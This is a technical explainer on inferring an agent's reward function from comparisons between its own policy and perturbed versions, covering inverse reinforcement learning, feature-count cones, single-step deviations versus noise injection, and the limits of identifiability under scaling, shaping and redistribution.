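# Inferring an agent's values from comparisons between its own policy and perturbed versions of it

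## What does it mean to infer values from an agent's ranking of its own policies?

Inferring values from policy comparisons is a way to work out an agent's objective when nobody can inspect it directly. An observer compares the agent's usual behaviour with deliberately altered versions of it, and knows or assumes that the usual behaviour achieves the agent's objective better. The observer then tries to reconstruct the objective from many such comparisons. This is a variant of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour, and is related to older problems in economics and control theory.

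A delivery robot carries a parcel from a depot to a customer's door, and its usual route always gets it there at step 3. An engineer then alters its controller so that it sometimes turns at random. With this change, the robot still arrives at step 3 in half of the runs, but arrives at step 9 in the other half. Suppose an observer knows only that the usual route is better than the route with random turns by the robot's own objective. That objective could be quick delivery, but it could also be saving battery, keeping off the main road, or spending time on Elm Street, because the random turns make the robot do worse on all of these at once.

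Researchers usually describe such a case as a Markov decision process, a model of decisions taken one step at a time. A *state* is a situation the robot can be in, described here by the corner where it stands and whether it still has the parcel. An *action* is something it can do there, such as turning left. The environment determines how likely each next state is after each action. A *policy* gives the robot's action, or the probability of each action, in every state, so the usual route is one policy. A *reward function* scores each state or action and is the candidate description of what the agent values.

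Rewards attach to single steps, while a policy plays out over many, so something has to add them up. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define the total for one run as

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $R$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and landing in state $s_{t+1}$. The discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot's reward is 10 for the delivery and nothing for anything else, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Delivery at step 3 then counts 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, and delivery at step 9 only 10 × 0.9⁹ = 3.87. The *return* of a policy, written $J(\pi)$, is the average of $G$ over the runs that the policy can produce. That makes 7.29 for the usual route and 5.58 for the route with random turns.

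A *perturbed policy* is the agent's own policy after a deliberate change. The change can mix in random actions, as here, or replace a single action, such as making a robot turn left at one corner where it used to turn right. A *policy ordering* is the statement that one policy has at least as high a return as another, $J(\pi) \geq J(\pi')$. The observer knows the ordering but not the two returns or the reward behind them.

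An agent's ranking of its own policies may not correspond to any reward function. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that some orderings of policies match no reward function, at least if the reward depends only on the current step, which is the usual restriction in the field. One example has two states with two actions in each, and so four policies. A designer wants three of them to tie for best and the fourth to be worse. No reward function can produce this ordering, because if swapping the action in either state alone does not lower the return, swapping both does not lower it either. An observer who tries to infer a reward from an agent's ranking therefore assumes that some reward could produce that ranking.

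Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy with a high return. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from an observed policy and infers a reward function that would explain it. Rudolf Kálmán posed the inverse problem for control systems in 1964, and in 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterises all the reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal. Far too many qualify, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from worse ones, so comparison with inferior policies has been part of IRL from early on.

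Route choice has also given IRL one of its largest real applications. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), the states are road segments connected by turns, and the data are trips that people took with navigation switched on. Travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery without listing their reasons, and the learned reward has to account for all of these factors. With that reward, the system matched the exact route of about 50% of driving trips worldwide, against 43% for a hand-designed reward. The data contain only the trips people took, with no worse versions for comparison, whereas a policy ordering also includes a specific alternative that ranks below the agent's own policy.

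### Assumed, revealed and stated orderings

Somebody has to vouch for the claim that the usual route beats the random one, and much depends on who it is.

The observer can assume the ranking without offering the robot a choice. Random turns make most competent drivers worse, so an observer who has watched the robot can add noise to a copy of its policy and treat the result as inferior. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) built the ranking method D-REX on this premise in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. They assume that the demonstrated behaviour is better than purely random behaviour and that more noise means worse performance, and they call this assumption weak. A computer can easily generate as many ranked pairs as the observer wants. But the method assumes the agent is competent. If the robot has a habit of driving into a dead end, a random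 turn that avoids it raises the robot's return, and the assumed ordering is backwards.

An agent can also reveal its ranking by declining a variant it could have used. For example, the robot might leave its random-turn mode off when it could have switched it on. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) interpret many kinds of behaviour this way, as roughly rational choices from an often implicit set of options. For instance, when a person switches a robot off, they could have done nothing, so the robot should infer that they prefer it to stop rather than do whatever it was about to do.

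A rejected variant is evidence about the agent's objective only if the agent could have used it and knew that it could. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, fuller pack. An observer who thinks the shopper saw both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Freedman and colleagues also simulated the problem in small grid worlds. In one, the simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, and therefore demonstrated a long path that crossed some lava. The learner treated a lava-free path as an option the person had considered and rejected, so its estimate of the reward was badly wrong. Randomly generated mistakes about the options were mostly harmless (the median loss was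 zero for every type of mistake they tried), but in the worst cases the learner's estimate moved towards the opposite of the true reward.

Finally, an observer can ask the agent to rank the policies. Because the question names both policies, the observer knows the agent has noticed the alternative, and can also ask about variants the agent has never used. But the observer has to trust that the agent pictures the altered policy correctly and answers by the same standard that drives its behaviour. Social scientists have long doubted that people do the latter. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which applies the distinction between stated and revealed preferences to large language models, notes that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable responses.

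Whether the agent can give a neutral answer also matters. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values that language models endorse in the abstract with their choices in concrete scenarios. The two agreed much better when the models could answer the abstract questions neutrally but had to choose in the scenarios. Agreement fell to around zero or below when the models could stay neutral in the scenarios, where many kept answering "Depends" or "Equal Preference".

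An assumed ordering is a claim about the actual returns of two policies, whereas a revealed or stated ordering shows, at best, which policy the agent *expects* to do better. The two agree if the agent has an accurate picture of its own policies. But a robot with an out-of-date map may reject a variant of its policy that would have earned a higher return. An observer who takes the rejection as evidence that the variant has a lower return will then draw the wrong conclusion about the robot's objective because of an error in its map.

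### Choices with some error in them

Even an agent with clear preferences sometimes picks the worse option, so many methods replace the flat inequality with a probability. The usual formula comes from a rule for choice that R. Duncan Luce formulated in 1959. For two options it coincides with the Bradley–Terry model, which can rate sports teams from their match results. The probability of choosing an option rises with the exponential of its score:

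$$P(\pi \text{ over } \pi') = \frac{e^{\beta J(\pi)}}{e^{\beta J(\pi)} + e^{\beta J(\pi')}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(J(\pi) - J(\pi'))}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how closely the choice follows the score. The robot's two policies have returns of 7.29 and 5.58, a difference of 1.71. With $\beta = 1$, the robot picks its usual route with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1.71})$, or about 85%. With $\beta = 0.1$ the probability is 54%, and with $\beta = 5$ it is 99.98%. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the rule becomes the strict inequality again. The probability depends only on the difference between the returns, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. Because $\beta$ multiplies that difference, we cannot tell from choices alone whether an agent is careless with strong preferences or careful with weak ones.

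An observer can use the formula in reverse to infer the robot's values from its choices. Suppose the observer considers two hypotheses equally likely: the robot wants prompt delivery, with the rewards above, or it has no preference between the two policies and picks either with probability 50%. Seeing the robot choose its usual route once raises the probability of the prompt-delivery hypothesis from 50% to 63%. Five such choices in a row raise it to 93%, if they are independent and $\beta$ is 1.

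Jeon and colleagues justify the rule as the one that assumes the least (the maximum-entropy one) about an agent that on average comes within a fixed distance of the best available reward. This makes the rule a reasonable choice when the observer knows nothing else about the agent's errors, but it poorly describes an agent whose errors all go in the same direction. D-REX applies the same formula to assumed orderings, where no agent has chosen anything, and there it is only a training penalty on reward functions that rank a noisier run above a cleaner one.

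### What counts as success

Recovering the exact reward function is the most demanding aim, and orderings of policies cannot achieve it. Doubling every reward doubles every return but leaves every ordering unchanged, and so do other, less obvious changes to the reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) accepts that exact recovery is impossible in IRL and grades the observer's guess by standards of varying strictness. The weakest requires only that the guess imply the same best action as the true reward, while the strongest requires it to come close to the true value of every action.

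How much an observer can infer depends on the agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the observer knows only that the agent's average shortfall against the best policy goes to zero, the observer can learn the best action, but is not guaranteed in general to learn more. If the agent's choices converge to Luce's rule, the observer can estimate the values themselves, provided $\beta$ and the sum of the rewards are fixed in advance. The agent's mistakes make this possible, because how often it picks a second-best option shows how much worse that option is.

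Many uses don't require the exact reward. Skalse and colleagues note that an observer who only wants to compute an optimal policy can use any reward that has the same optimal policies as the true one. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) adds that people almost always know in advance how they want to use a learned reward, so they can usually tell which differences between candidate rewards matter.

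But this standard is poorly suited to comparisons among perturbed policies, because a reward can rank the agent's policy first and be wrong about everything below it. Brown and colleagues prove that a learned reward can make the expert's policy optimal yet rate two other policies as equal when one is far worse. For example, a reward that gives the robot 10 points for delivery by step 3, and nothing otherwise, makes the usual route optimal but rates a late delivery the same as dropping the parcel in a canal.

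A more useful test is whether the reward predicts what the agent will do in new conditions. Suppose the city closes Elm Street, which is on the robot's usual route. A reward of 10 points for delivery predicts a detour. A reward of one point for every step on Elm Street may also rank the usual route above the random turns, but it gives the robot no reason to deliver the parcel once the street is closed.

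Copying the agent's behaviour does not avoid this problem. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) examines a copy that repeats the agent's actions in the states the agent visited and acts at random everywhere else. In a new environment, the copy can behave meaninglessly. Gleave (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, makes a related criticism of how researchers evaluate learned rewards. Most train a policy on the learned reward and then judge the policy, which gives no information about what that reward would encourage in even a slightly different environment.

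Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure how well a learned reward transfers to new conditions. For each environment in a set, they take the policy that is optimal under the learned reward and calculate how far it falls short of the best policy, judged by the agent's true reward. The score is the worst shortfall in the set. Demonstrations from a single environment generally leave the reward too ambiguous to score well, but earlier work had found that as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. By choosing which environments to observe the agent in, Villin and colleagues learned an equally transferable reward from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared against. Their main results assume an agent that is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness.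 Perturbing a policy changes the agent's behavior but not its environment, so even many comparisons from one town may identify a driver's best route there without predicting the detour the driver would take if a road closed.

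## What does each ordering say about the reward?

A policy's return depends on what the policy makes happen and on how much the agent cares about it. An observer who knows the environment can calculate what happens, and wants to infer how much the agent cares. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two by treating the reward as a weighted sum of known features. A *feature* is a measurable aspect of a state, such as whether the robot is handing over the parcel. If $\phi(s)$ lists the features of state $s$ and $w$ lists the weight the agent puts on each, the reward is $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum:

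$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w \cdot \phi(s_t)\Big] = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

The numbers in $\mu(\pi)$ are the policy's *feature counts*, the expected discounted amount of each feature that the policy produces.

This assumption is weaker than it looks. With one feature per state, the weights are the rewards of the states, so any reward on states fits the formula. The features can also be complicated, such as the activations of a neural network. Problems arise when a short list of features omits something the agent cares about, because the observer then has to explain every ordering with the listed features.

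### Half-spaces and cones

Suppose the observer of the delivery robot considers two features: delivering the parcel, and being on Elm Street. The usual route runs along Elm Street at steps 1 and 2, before the delivery at step 3. With random turns, the robot leaves Elm Street after step 1 in the half of the runs that arrive late, at step 9. The engineer also tries a third policy, which misses a turn, stays on Elm Street until step 4 and delivers at step 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the feature counts are:

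| Policy | Delivery | Elm Street |
|---|---|---|
| Usual route | 0.729 | 1.710 |
| Random turns | 0.558 | 1.305 |
| Missed turn | 0.590 | 3.095 |

If the usual route ranks above the random turns, the weights must satisfy

$$0.171\, w_{\text{delivery}} + 0.405\, w_{\text{Elm}} \geq 0$$

where the coefficients are the differences between the first two rows. On a graph with one weight on each axis, this inequality keeps everything on one side of a straight line through the origin. With more features the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and the side that survives is a *half-space*. Every ordering works this way:

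$$J(\pi) \geq J(\pi') \iff w \cdot (\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi')) \geq 0$$

The inequality rules out a robot that values delivery at 10 and each step on Elm Street at −5. But it allows a robot that values delivery at −1 and each step there at 1, which prefers not to deliver anything. One ordering permits half of the possible directions for the weights.

The missed turn rules out that odd candidate. If the usual route also ranks above the missed turn, then $w_{\text{delivery}} \geq 10\, w_{\text{Elm}}$, since otherwise the extra time on Elm Street would be worth the delay. Together the two orderings imply that the robot doesn't dislike delivering, and that a step on Elm Street is worth between −0.42 and 0.1 times as much as a delivery. The weights that satisfy both orderings form a wedge that covers about 8% of all directions. Mathematicians call such a region a *cone* because it contains every positive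 multiple of the weights in it.

Researchers use the size of the cone to measure how much the observer still doesn't know. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts all possible weights on the surface of a sphere and calculates how much of the surface remains after the cuts. Other researchers draw random weights and count how many fall inside the cone. Brown and Niekum (2018) point out in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this volume measure fails when the agent shows that two actions are equally good. The observer then gets two opposite inequalities, which together make an equation. The weights that satisfy it form a flat slice with no volume, so the measured uncertainty is zero, even though the slice can still contain infinitely many directions when there are three or more features.

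The tip of every cone is the zero reward, under which all policies tie. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) shows that an observer can exclude it by knowing that one policy beats another by at least some margin. Margins add up along a chain. If the usual route beats the random turns by at least 1, and the random turns beat staying parked by at least 2, then under any reward that fits, the best policy beats the worst by at least 3.

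These conditions are all linear, so we can search for suitable weights with linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. Abel and colleagues use it to construct a reward that produces a given ordering of policies in a finite environment, or to show that none exists. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Demonstrations cut the space of weights in the same way, but each one makes several cuts, since an optimal action has to be at least as good as every alternative in that state. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of feedback for a teacher who makes no mistakes. With five pieces of each, demonstrations left a smaller region of possible rewards than comparisons between pairs of runs. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left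 the smaller region, because they can also rank the bad options against one another. Brown and colleagues prove the corresponding result for policies, that a complete ranking never leaves more possible rewards than knowing only which policy is best. An observer who only compares the agent's own policy with altered versions gets no information about how the altered versions rank among themselves.

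### Why single changes are enough

A robot that can make any of four moves at each of 50 corners has 4⁵⁰ deterministic policies, more than 10³⁰, which is too many to compare with its own. But there are only 150 ways to change one move at one corner, and if none of these changes helps, no other policy does better.

To see why, let $V^\pi(s)$ be the return from following policy $\pi$ from state $s$, and let $Q^\pi(s,b)$ be the return from a *one-step deviation*, which takes action $b$ once in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Suppose one-step deviations never increase the return, so $Q^\pi(s,b) \leq V^\pi(s)$ for every $s$ and $b$.

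An agent could follow any rival policy $\pi'$ for $n$ steps before returning to $\pi$. For $n = 1$ this is a one-step deviation, so by assumption the agent gains nothing. For $n = 2$, the agent takes one rival action and arrives in a new state, where it has one rival action left. That last action is a one-step deviation, so the agent would do at least as well by returning to $\pi$ immediately. This leaves only the first rival action, which is also a one-step deviation and so gains nothing. The same argument extends to three steps, and so on for any $n$. Discounting makes rewards after step $n$ matter less and less as $n$ grows, so following $\pi'$ forever can't be better than following $\pi$.

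This is closely related to the *policy improvement theorem*, which states that if a policy's actions are at least as good as those of $\pi$ when each is tried once, then always following that policy is at least as good as following $\pi$. The theorem also applies when an engineer changes a move permanently. Taking $b$ on every visit to $s$ raises the return from $s$ if and only if taking it once does.

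Ng and Russell's description of the rewards that make a policy optimal, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, rests on this fact. In terms of feature counts, as Brown and Niekum state the result, the weights must satisfy

$$w \cdot \big(\mu_\pi^{(s,\pi(s))} - \mu_\pi^{(s,b)}\big) \geq 0 \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } b$$

where $\mu_\pi^{(s,b)}$ is the list of feature counts from taking $b$ in $s$ and then following $\pi$. Each one-step deviation contributes one half-space, and the rewards that make $\pi$ optimal are the cone where they all overlap. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, goes through the proof for rewards that depend only on the state. The reward of the current state is then the same whichever action the agent takes, so it cancels, and only the values of the states that come next matter.

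Brown and Niekum illustrate the cone with a grid of six cells, one grey and five white. The agent heads for an exit in the top left corner, detouring round the grey cell when it starts from the top right. This policy is optimal if both colours have negative weights and grey is bad enough to justify the detour. Watching the agent start from one of the other cells shows only that neither weight is positive and that grey is no better than white, so both colours could be equally bad. Watching it start from the top right corner reveals as much as seeing the whole policy.

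The starting point matters for comparisons too, because the proof requires the agent's policy to beat the deviations in *every* state. Suppose the robot always turns left from the depot and earns 10. If it turned right, it would reach the harbour, where its policy is to stop and earn nothing, although driving on would earn 100. Changing only the first turn lowers its return to 0, and changing only what it does at the harbour has no effect because it never goes there. An observer who starts every test at the depot therefore finds that no single change helps, even though making both would raise the return to 100. The observer has to start some of the tests at the harbour to notice this. Abel and colleagues give a simpler version of the problem, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. The policies have the same return under every reward, so no reward can rank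 one strictly above the other.

The observer also has to know how the environment responds to each action. An observer who can't tell where a right turn leads learns little from the fact that the robot does worse when it turns right.

### One choice with three outcomes

Adding random actions is the easiest way to make a worse policy, but it is less precise than making a single change and can lose a lot of information. For example, an agent chooses once between outcomes A, B and C, which are worth 10, 6 and 0 to it, and picks A. The observer doesn't know these values.

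Suppose we add uniform noise at level $\varepsilon$, which means that with probability $\varepsilon$ the agent picks one of the three outcomes at random. Using the letters for the rewards as well, the noisy policy has a return of $(1-\varepsilon)A + \varepsilon(A+B+C)/3$. Its shortfall against the agent's own policy is

$$A - \Big[(1-\varepsilon)A + \varepsilon\,\frac{A+B+C}{3}\Big] = \frac{\varepsilon}{3}\,(2A - B - C)$$

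The noise level only scales the shortfall. The return drops from 10 to 9.53 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and to 5.33 at $\varepsilon = 1$, but both comparisons imply the same inequality, $2A \geq B + C$. Ranking more noise levels against one another adds no further constraint. An observer who could measure the shortfall exactly would still learn only the value of $2A - B - C$.

Rewards of 5, 9 and 0 also satisfy this inequality, since 10 is more than 9. But they make B the best outcome, so an observer who settled on them would predict that the agent picks B, even though it has just picked A.

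Replacing A with B, and separately A with C, gives two inequalities, $A \geq B$ and $A \geq C$. Rewards of 5, 9 and 0 for A, B and C fail the first. Adding the inequalities gives $2A \geq B + C$ again, so uniform noise tests only the sum of the two differences. That sum can be positive even when one difference is negative. Here it is positive because A beats C by 5, while B beats A by only 4.

We can also calculate how many possible rewards each method leaves open. Suppose the observer initially treats the three rewards as independent draws from the same continuous, symmetric distribution, such as a bell curve.

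- Uniform noise leaves 1/2 of the possibilities. Reflecting all three rewards about the centre of the distribution reverses the sign of $2A - B - C$, so the positive and negative cases are equally likely.
- The two swaps leave 1/3, because each outcome is equally likely to be the best.
- A full ranking of A over B over C leaves 1/6, because there are six possible orders.

So a third of the rewards that pass the noise test make some outcome other than A the best. Only the first of these figures depends on symmetry. If the rewards follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare, 4/9 of them pass the noise test and the other two figures don't change.

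Noise takes only one comparison here, while the swaps take two, and a single swap also leaves 1/2 of the possibilities. But a second swap rules out more of them, whereas a second noise level doesn't, and the difference grows with the number of outcomes. With ten outcomes and a symmetric distribution, uniform noise still leaves 1/2 of the possibilities, while the nine swaps leave 1/10.

### Two choices in a row

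Noise levels stop being interchangeable when the agent makes more than one choice. Suppose it makes two, each between a right move and a wrong one. The reward is $x$ for two right moves, $y$ for a right move followed by a wrong one, and 0 for a wrong first move, whatever comes next. The agent makes both right moves, and the observer wants to know what this implies about $x$ and $y$.

Let $p$ be the probability that noise produces a wrong move at each step, so completely random behaviour has $p = 1/2$. The first move is wrong in a fraction $p$ of the runs, which costs the agent $x$. The first move is right and the second wrong in a fraction $(1-p)p$ of the runs, which changes its payoff from $x$ to $y$. The agent's own policy is at least as good as the noisy one if the loss is at least as large as any gain:

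$$p\,x \;\geq\; (1-p)\,p\,(y - x)$$

With completely random moves, a wrong first move is twice as common as a right move followed by a wrong one, so the inequality becomes $2x \geq y - x$, or $y \leq 3x$. With very slight noise, the two mistakes are almost equally common, and the inequality approaches $x \geq y - x$, or $y \leq 2x$. Changing only the second move gives $y \leq x$.

Comparisons at different noise levels give different information about the reward because an agent that goes wrong at the first step doesn't reach the second. More noise makes that early mistake more frequent, so the comparison depends less on what happens at the second step. In the example with one choice, there was no second step, so more noise only made the same shortfall bigger.

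If $x = 10$ and $y = 15$, the agent's policy beats the noisy policy at every noise level, although the agent would earn more by making a wrong second move. An observer who only added noise would accept these payoffs, but one who changed the second move alone would reject them.

The table shows how much each set of comparisons leaves if $x$ and $y$ are independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero.

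| Comparisons | What they imply | Possibilities left |
|---|---|---|
| Own policy against full noise | $y \leq 3x$ | 50% |
| Own policy against very slight noise | $y \leq 2x$ | 50% |
| Own policy against every noise level | $y \leq 2x$ and $y \leq 3x$ | 47.7% |
| Every noise level against every other | $y \leq 2x$ and $x \geq 0$ | 42.6% |
| Own policy against each single change | $y \leq x$ and $x \geq 0$ | 37.5% |

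Using several noise levels helps a little, because comparisons between two very noisy policies add the condition $x \geq 0$, which doesn't follow from comparing the agent's own policy with noisy ones. But even a complete ranking of the noise levels leaves more possible rewards than two well-chosen changes to the policy do.

The same thing happens in larger environments. If the noise is slight, most runs that go wrong contain only one random action, so we can add up the damage from each state separately:

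$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_\varepsilon) \approx \varepsilon \sum_s d(s)\, \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_b \big(V^\pi(s) - Q^\pi(s,b)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\varepsilon$ is the noisy policy, $d(s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to state $s$, and $|A|$ is the number of actions. Each term in the last bracket is the value lost by a one-step deviation, and for an optimal policy none of these terms is negative. The comparison with noise shows only that their weighted sum isn't negative. For the robot with 50 corners, this replaces 150 conditions with one, in which corners the robot never visits have zero weight. With heavier noise, the robot visits some of those corners, which changes the weights, but each comparison still gives a single inequality.

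Brown and colleagues argue that noise reveals which features matter. Features that become more common as noise increases are probably bad for the agent, and features that become rarer are probably good. They suggest that a feature that is equally common at every noise level probably has no effect on the reward, so the learner can ignore it. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it doesn't follow from the orderings. When a feature's counts don't change, its coefficient in every inequality is zero, so its weight could be anything. For example, a robot might care a great deal about driving on the left, but if random turns leave it on the left just as often as before, the orderings won't show that preference.

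## How much of the objective can the orderings recover?

Suppose an observer could rank all the policies the robot might follow, including those that choose between moves at random. This ranking still would not single out the robot's reward function, because some changes to a reward function leave the ranking unchanged.

### Changes that no ranking reveals

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, like the doubling in the first section, does not change the orderings. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change them either if runs never end. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an extra 2 per step raises every return by 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. But if the run ends at delivery, the extra reward favours slow policies. The robot's usual route then has a return of 14.17 and the route with random turns 15.53, so the observed ordering rules this reward out. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026),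 a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, treats constant shifts as harmless only when the length of a run is fixed or controlled.

A less obvious change is *potential-based shaping*. Give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward for each step to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For example, let the potential be 8 on Elm Street and 0 everywhere else. The robot now gains 7.2 for turning into Elm Street, loses 0.8 for each step it stays there, and loses 8 for leaving. Its usual route turns in at step 0, stays at step 1 and leaves at step 2, so the changes come to

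$$7.2 - 0.8 \times 0.9 - 8 \times 0.9^2 = 7.2 - 0.72 - 6.48 = 0$$

Every other visit to Elm Street also adds up to zero, however long it lasts. In general, the potential of each later state is added once and subtracted once. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state, and this term is the same for every policy. The observer therefore can't distinguish a robot that enjoys turning into Elm Street and hates leaving it from one that doesn't care about the street.

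*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes shaping as a common way to build prior knowledge of a task into the reward without changing how policies rank. But the cancellation requires both policies to have the same distribution of starting states. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that if these distributions differ, some choice of potential reverses the ranking.

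Another change to the reward is possible when the environment responds at random. Suppose a left turn leads to a clear street half the time and to a traffic jam otherwise. A reward of 4 for the clear street and 0 for the jam has the same average as a reward of 2 for each, so switching between them changes no policy's return. Skalse and colleagues call this *$S'$-redistribution*, after the symbol for the next state. It also allows any reward for a transition that never happens.

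*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if positive scaling, shaping and redistribution turn one into the other. (A constant shift is shaping with the same potential everywhere.) If each of the robot's four moves at each of 50 corners has its own reward, the reward function consists of 200 numbers. If the robot can reach every corner, shaping leaves one number per corner free and scaling leaves one more, so a complete ranking determines the other 149.

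Much of the information about the objective beyond the order of outcomes comes from randomised policies. Suppose an agent chooses between outcomes A, B and C, worth 10, 6 and 0. Ranking the three plain choices shows only their order. Comparing B with a policy that picks A with probability $p$ and C otherwise shows more. B ranks higher when $p$ is below 0.6 and lower when it is above, so B's value is exactly 60% of the way from C's to A's. But the agent's own policy is to pick A, so both policies in this comparison are altered ones, and an observer who only compares the agent's own policy with altered ones never makes this comparison.

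A reward that is zero everywhere, or that consists entirely of shaping, satisfies every weak ordering, $J(\pi) \geq J(\pi')$, and fails every strict one, $J(\pi) > J(\pi')$. Strict orderings exclude these rewards but not others arbitrarily close to them, so requiring strict orderings hardly shrinks the set of candidates.

An ordering also gives no information about states that neither policy reaches. If no compared policy reaches the harbour, the robot might value a visit there at a million or at minus a million. Skalse and colleagues show that an observer who knows the robot is optimal can rule out values so high that the robot should have gone to the harbour, but the value could still be arbitrarily low.

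### How much a ranking adds to knowing the best policy

Brown and colleagues give three results about what rankings contribute. Proposition 1, discussed in the first section, shows that a learned reward can identify the best policy without recovering the ranking of the rest. If the agent's usual action then starts leading to a different outcome, such a reward may give the agent no reason to prefer a mediocre outcome to a terrible one. Ranking the inferior outcomes as well shows which is worse, but not by how much.

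A total ranking never leaves more possible rewards than knowing only the best policy does (Proposition 2). Knowing the best policy restricts the reward to one half-space per rival policy, and a total ranking includes all of these restrictions and adds more from comparisons between rivals.

Without these extra half-spaces, the ranking of the other policies is usually undetermined. Skalse and Abate prove that, in every environment except those with one state and two actions, two rewards can have the same optimal policies but rank other policies differently.

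Corollary 1 estimates how fast rankings narrow the candidates. If each random half-space removes half of the remaining wrong candidates, $k$ half-spaces leave a fraction $2^{-k}$ of the original wrong candidates. Seven leave about 0.8%.

The proof assumes that the observer draws comparisons uniformly from all true rankings of pairs of runs, and that each comparison is equally likely to eliminate any remaining candidate. The second assumption is too generous, because a candidate that nearly agrees with the true reward fails very few comparisons. Suppose there are two features, and the half-spaces are equally likely to face in any direction that the true weights allow. A candidate at angle $\theta$ from the true weights then fails a random comparison with probability $\theta/\pi$, so the average fraction that survives $k$ comparisons is

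$$\frac{1}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi} \Big(1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}\Big)^k d\theta = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

With two features, seven comparisons leave 12.5% of the possible objectives, and reaching 1% takes 99 comparisons. Seven comparisons leave about 6% with three features and 0.85% with a hundred. The corollary is a good guide to the first few comparisons when there are many features. After that, progress slows because the remaining objectives form a narrow cone that most random cuts miss.

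Orderings made with noise are much less varied than random half-spaces, because they all compare the same policy at different levels of disturbance. In the earlier example with one choice, extra noise levels ruled out no more candidates. Brown and colleagues say that sampling random half-spaces is infeasible in practice, and they use noise instead. The corollary gives a reason to want varied comparisons, but it doesn't predict how much D-REX's comparisons reveal.

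### What other kinds of data identify

Some agents reveal as much through their ordinary behaviour as a complete ranking would. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that maximise their reward plus a number $\lambda$ times the *entropy* of their choices, which measures how evenly they spread those choices over the actions. Such an agent's choices follow a form of Luce's rule, so their frequencies show how much better one action is than another.

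Even so, the observer can pick any number $v(s)$ for each state and find exactly one reward that fits both those numbers and the observed policy:

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. The terms with $v$ are again shaping, with $-v$ as the potential. For the robot with 200 rewards, the policy supplies 150 independent probabilities and leaves 50 numbers free. If the observer knows $\lambda$, that also fixes the scale, so watching this agent reveals slightly more than a complete ranking of its policies. This holds only if the agent's randomness follows the formula.

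Economists had already found the same limit, which more data of the same kind does not remove. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces it to 2002 work by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar on models of people's choices over time. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, where the reward is determined except for shaping and changes to the reward where the optimal policy never goes.

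*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the reward becomes exactly identifiable if the observer knows some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. For example, knowing that the robot gets zero reward for standing still in any state fixes all 50 free numbers. The observer has to know this from a source other than the robot's behaviour. Other methods choose a reward by convention. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) imposes a normalisation that selects one of the compatible rewards, which may not be the true one.

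Treating the learned action scores as rewards is riskier. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) points out that demonstrations show which actions an agent prefers in a state but not how good the state is. The missing amount generally isn't a shaping term, so a planner that maximises these scores over many steps may produce a different policy.

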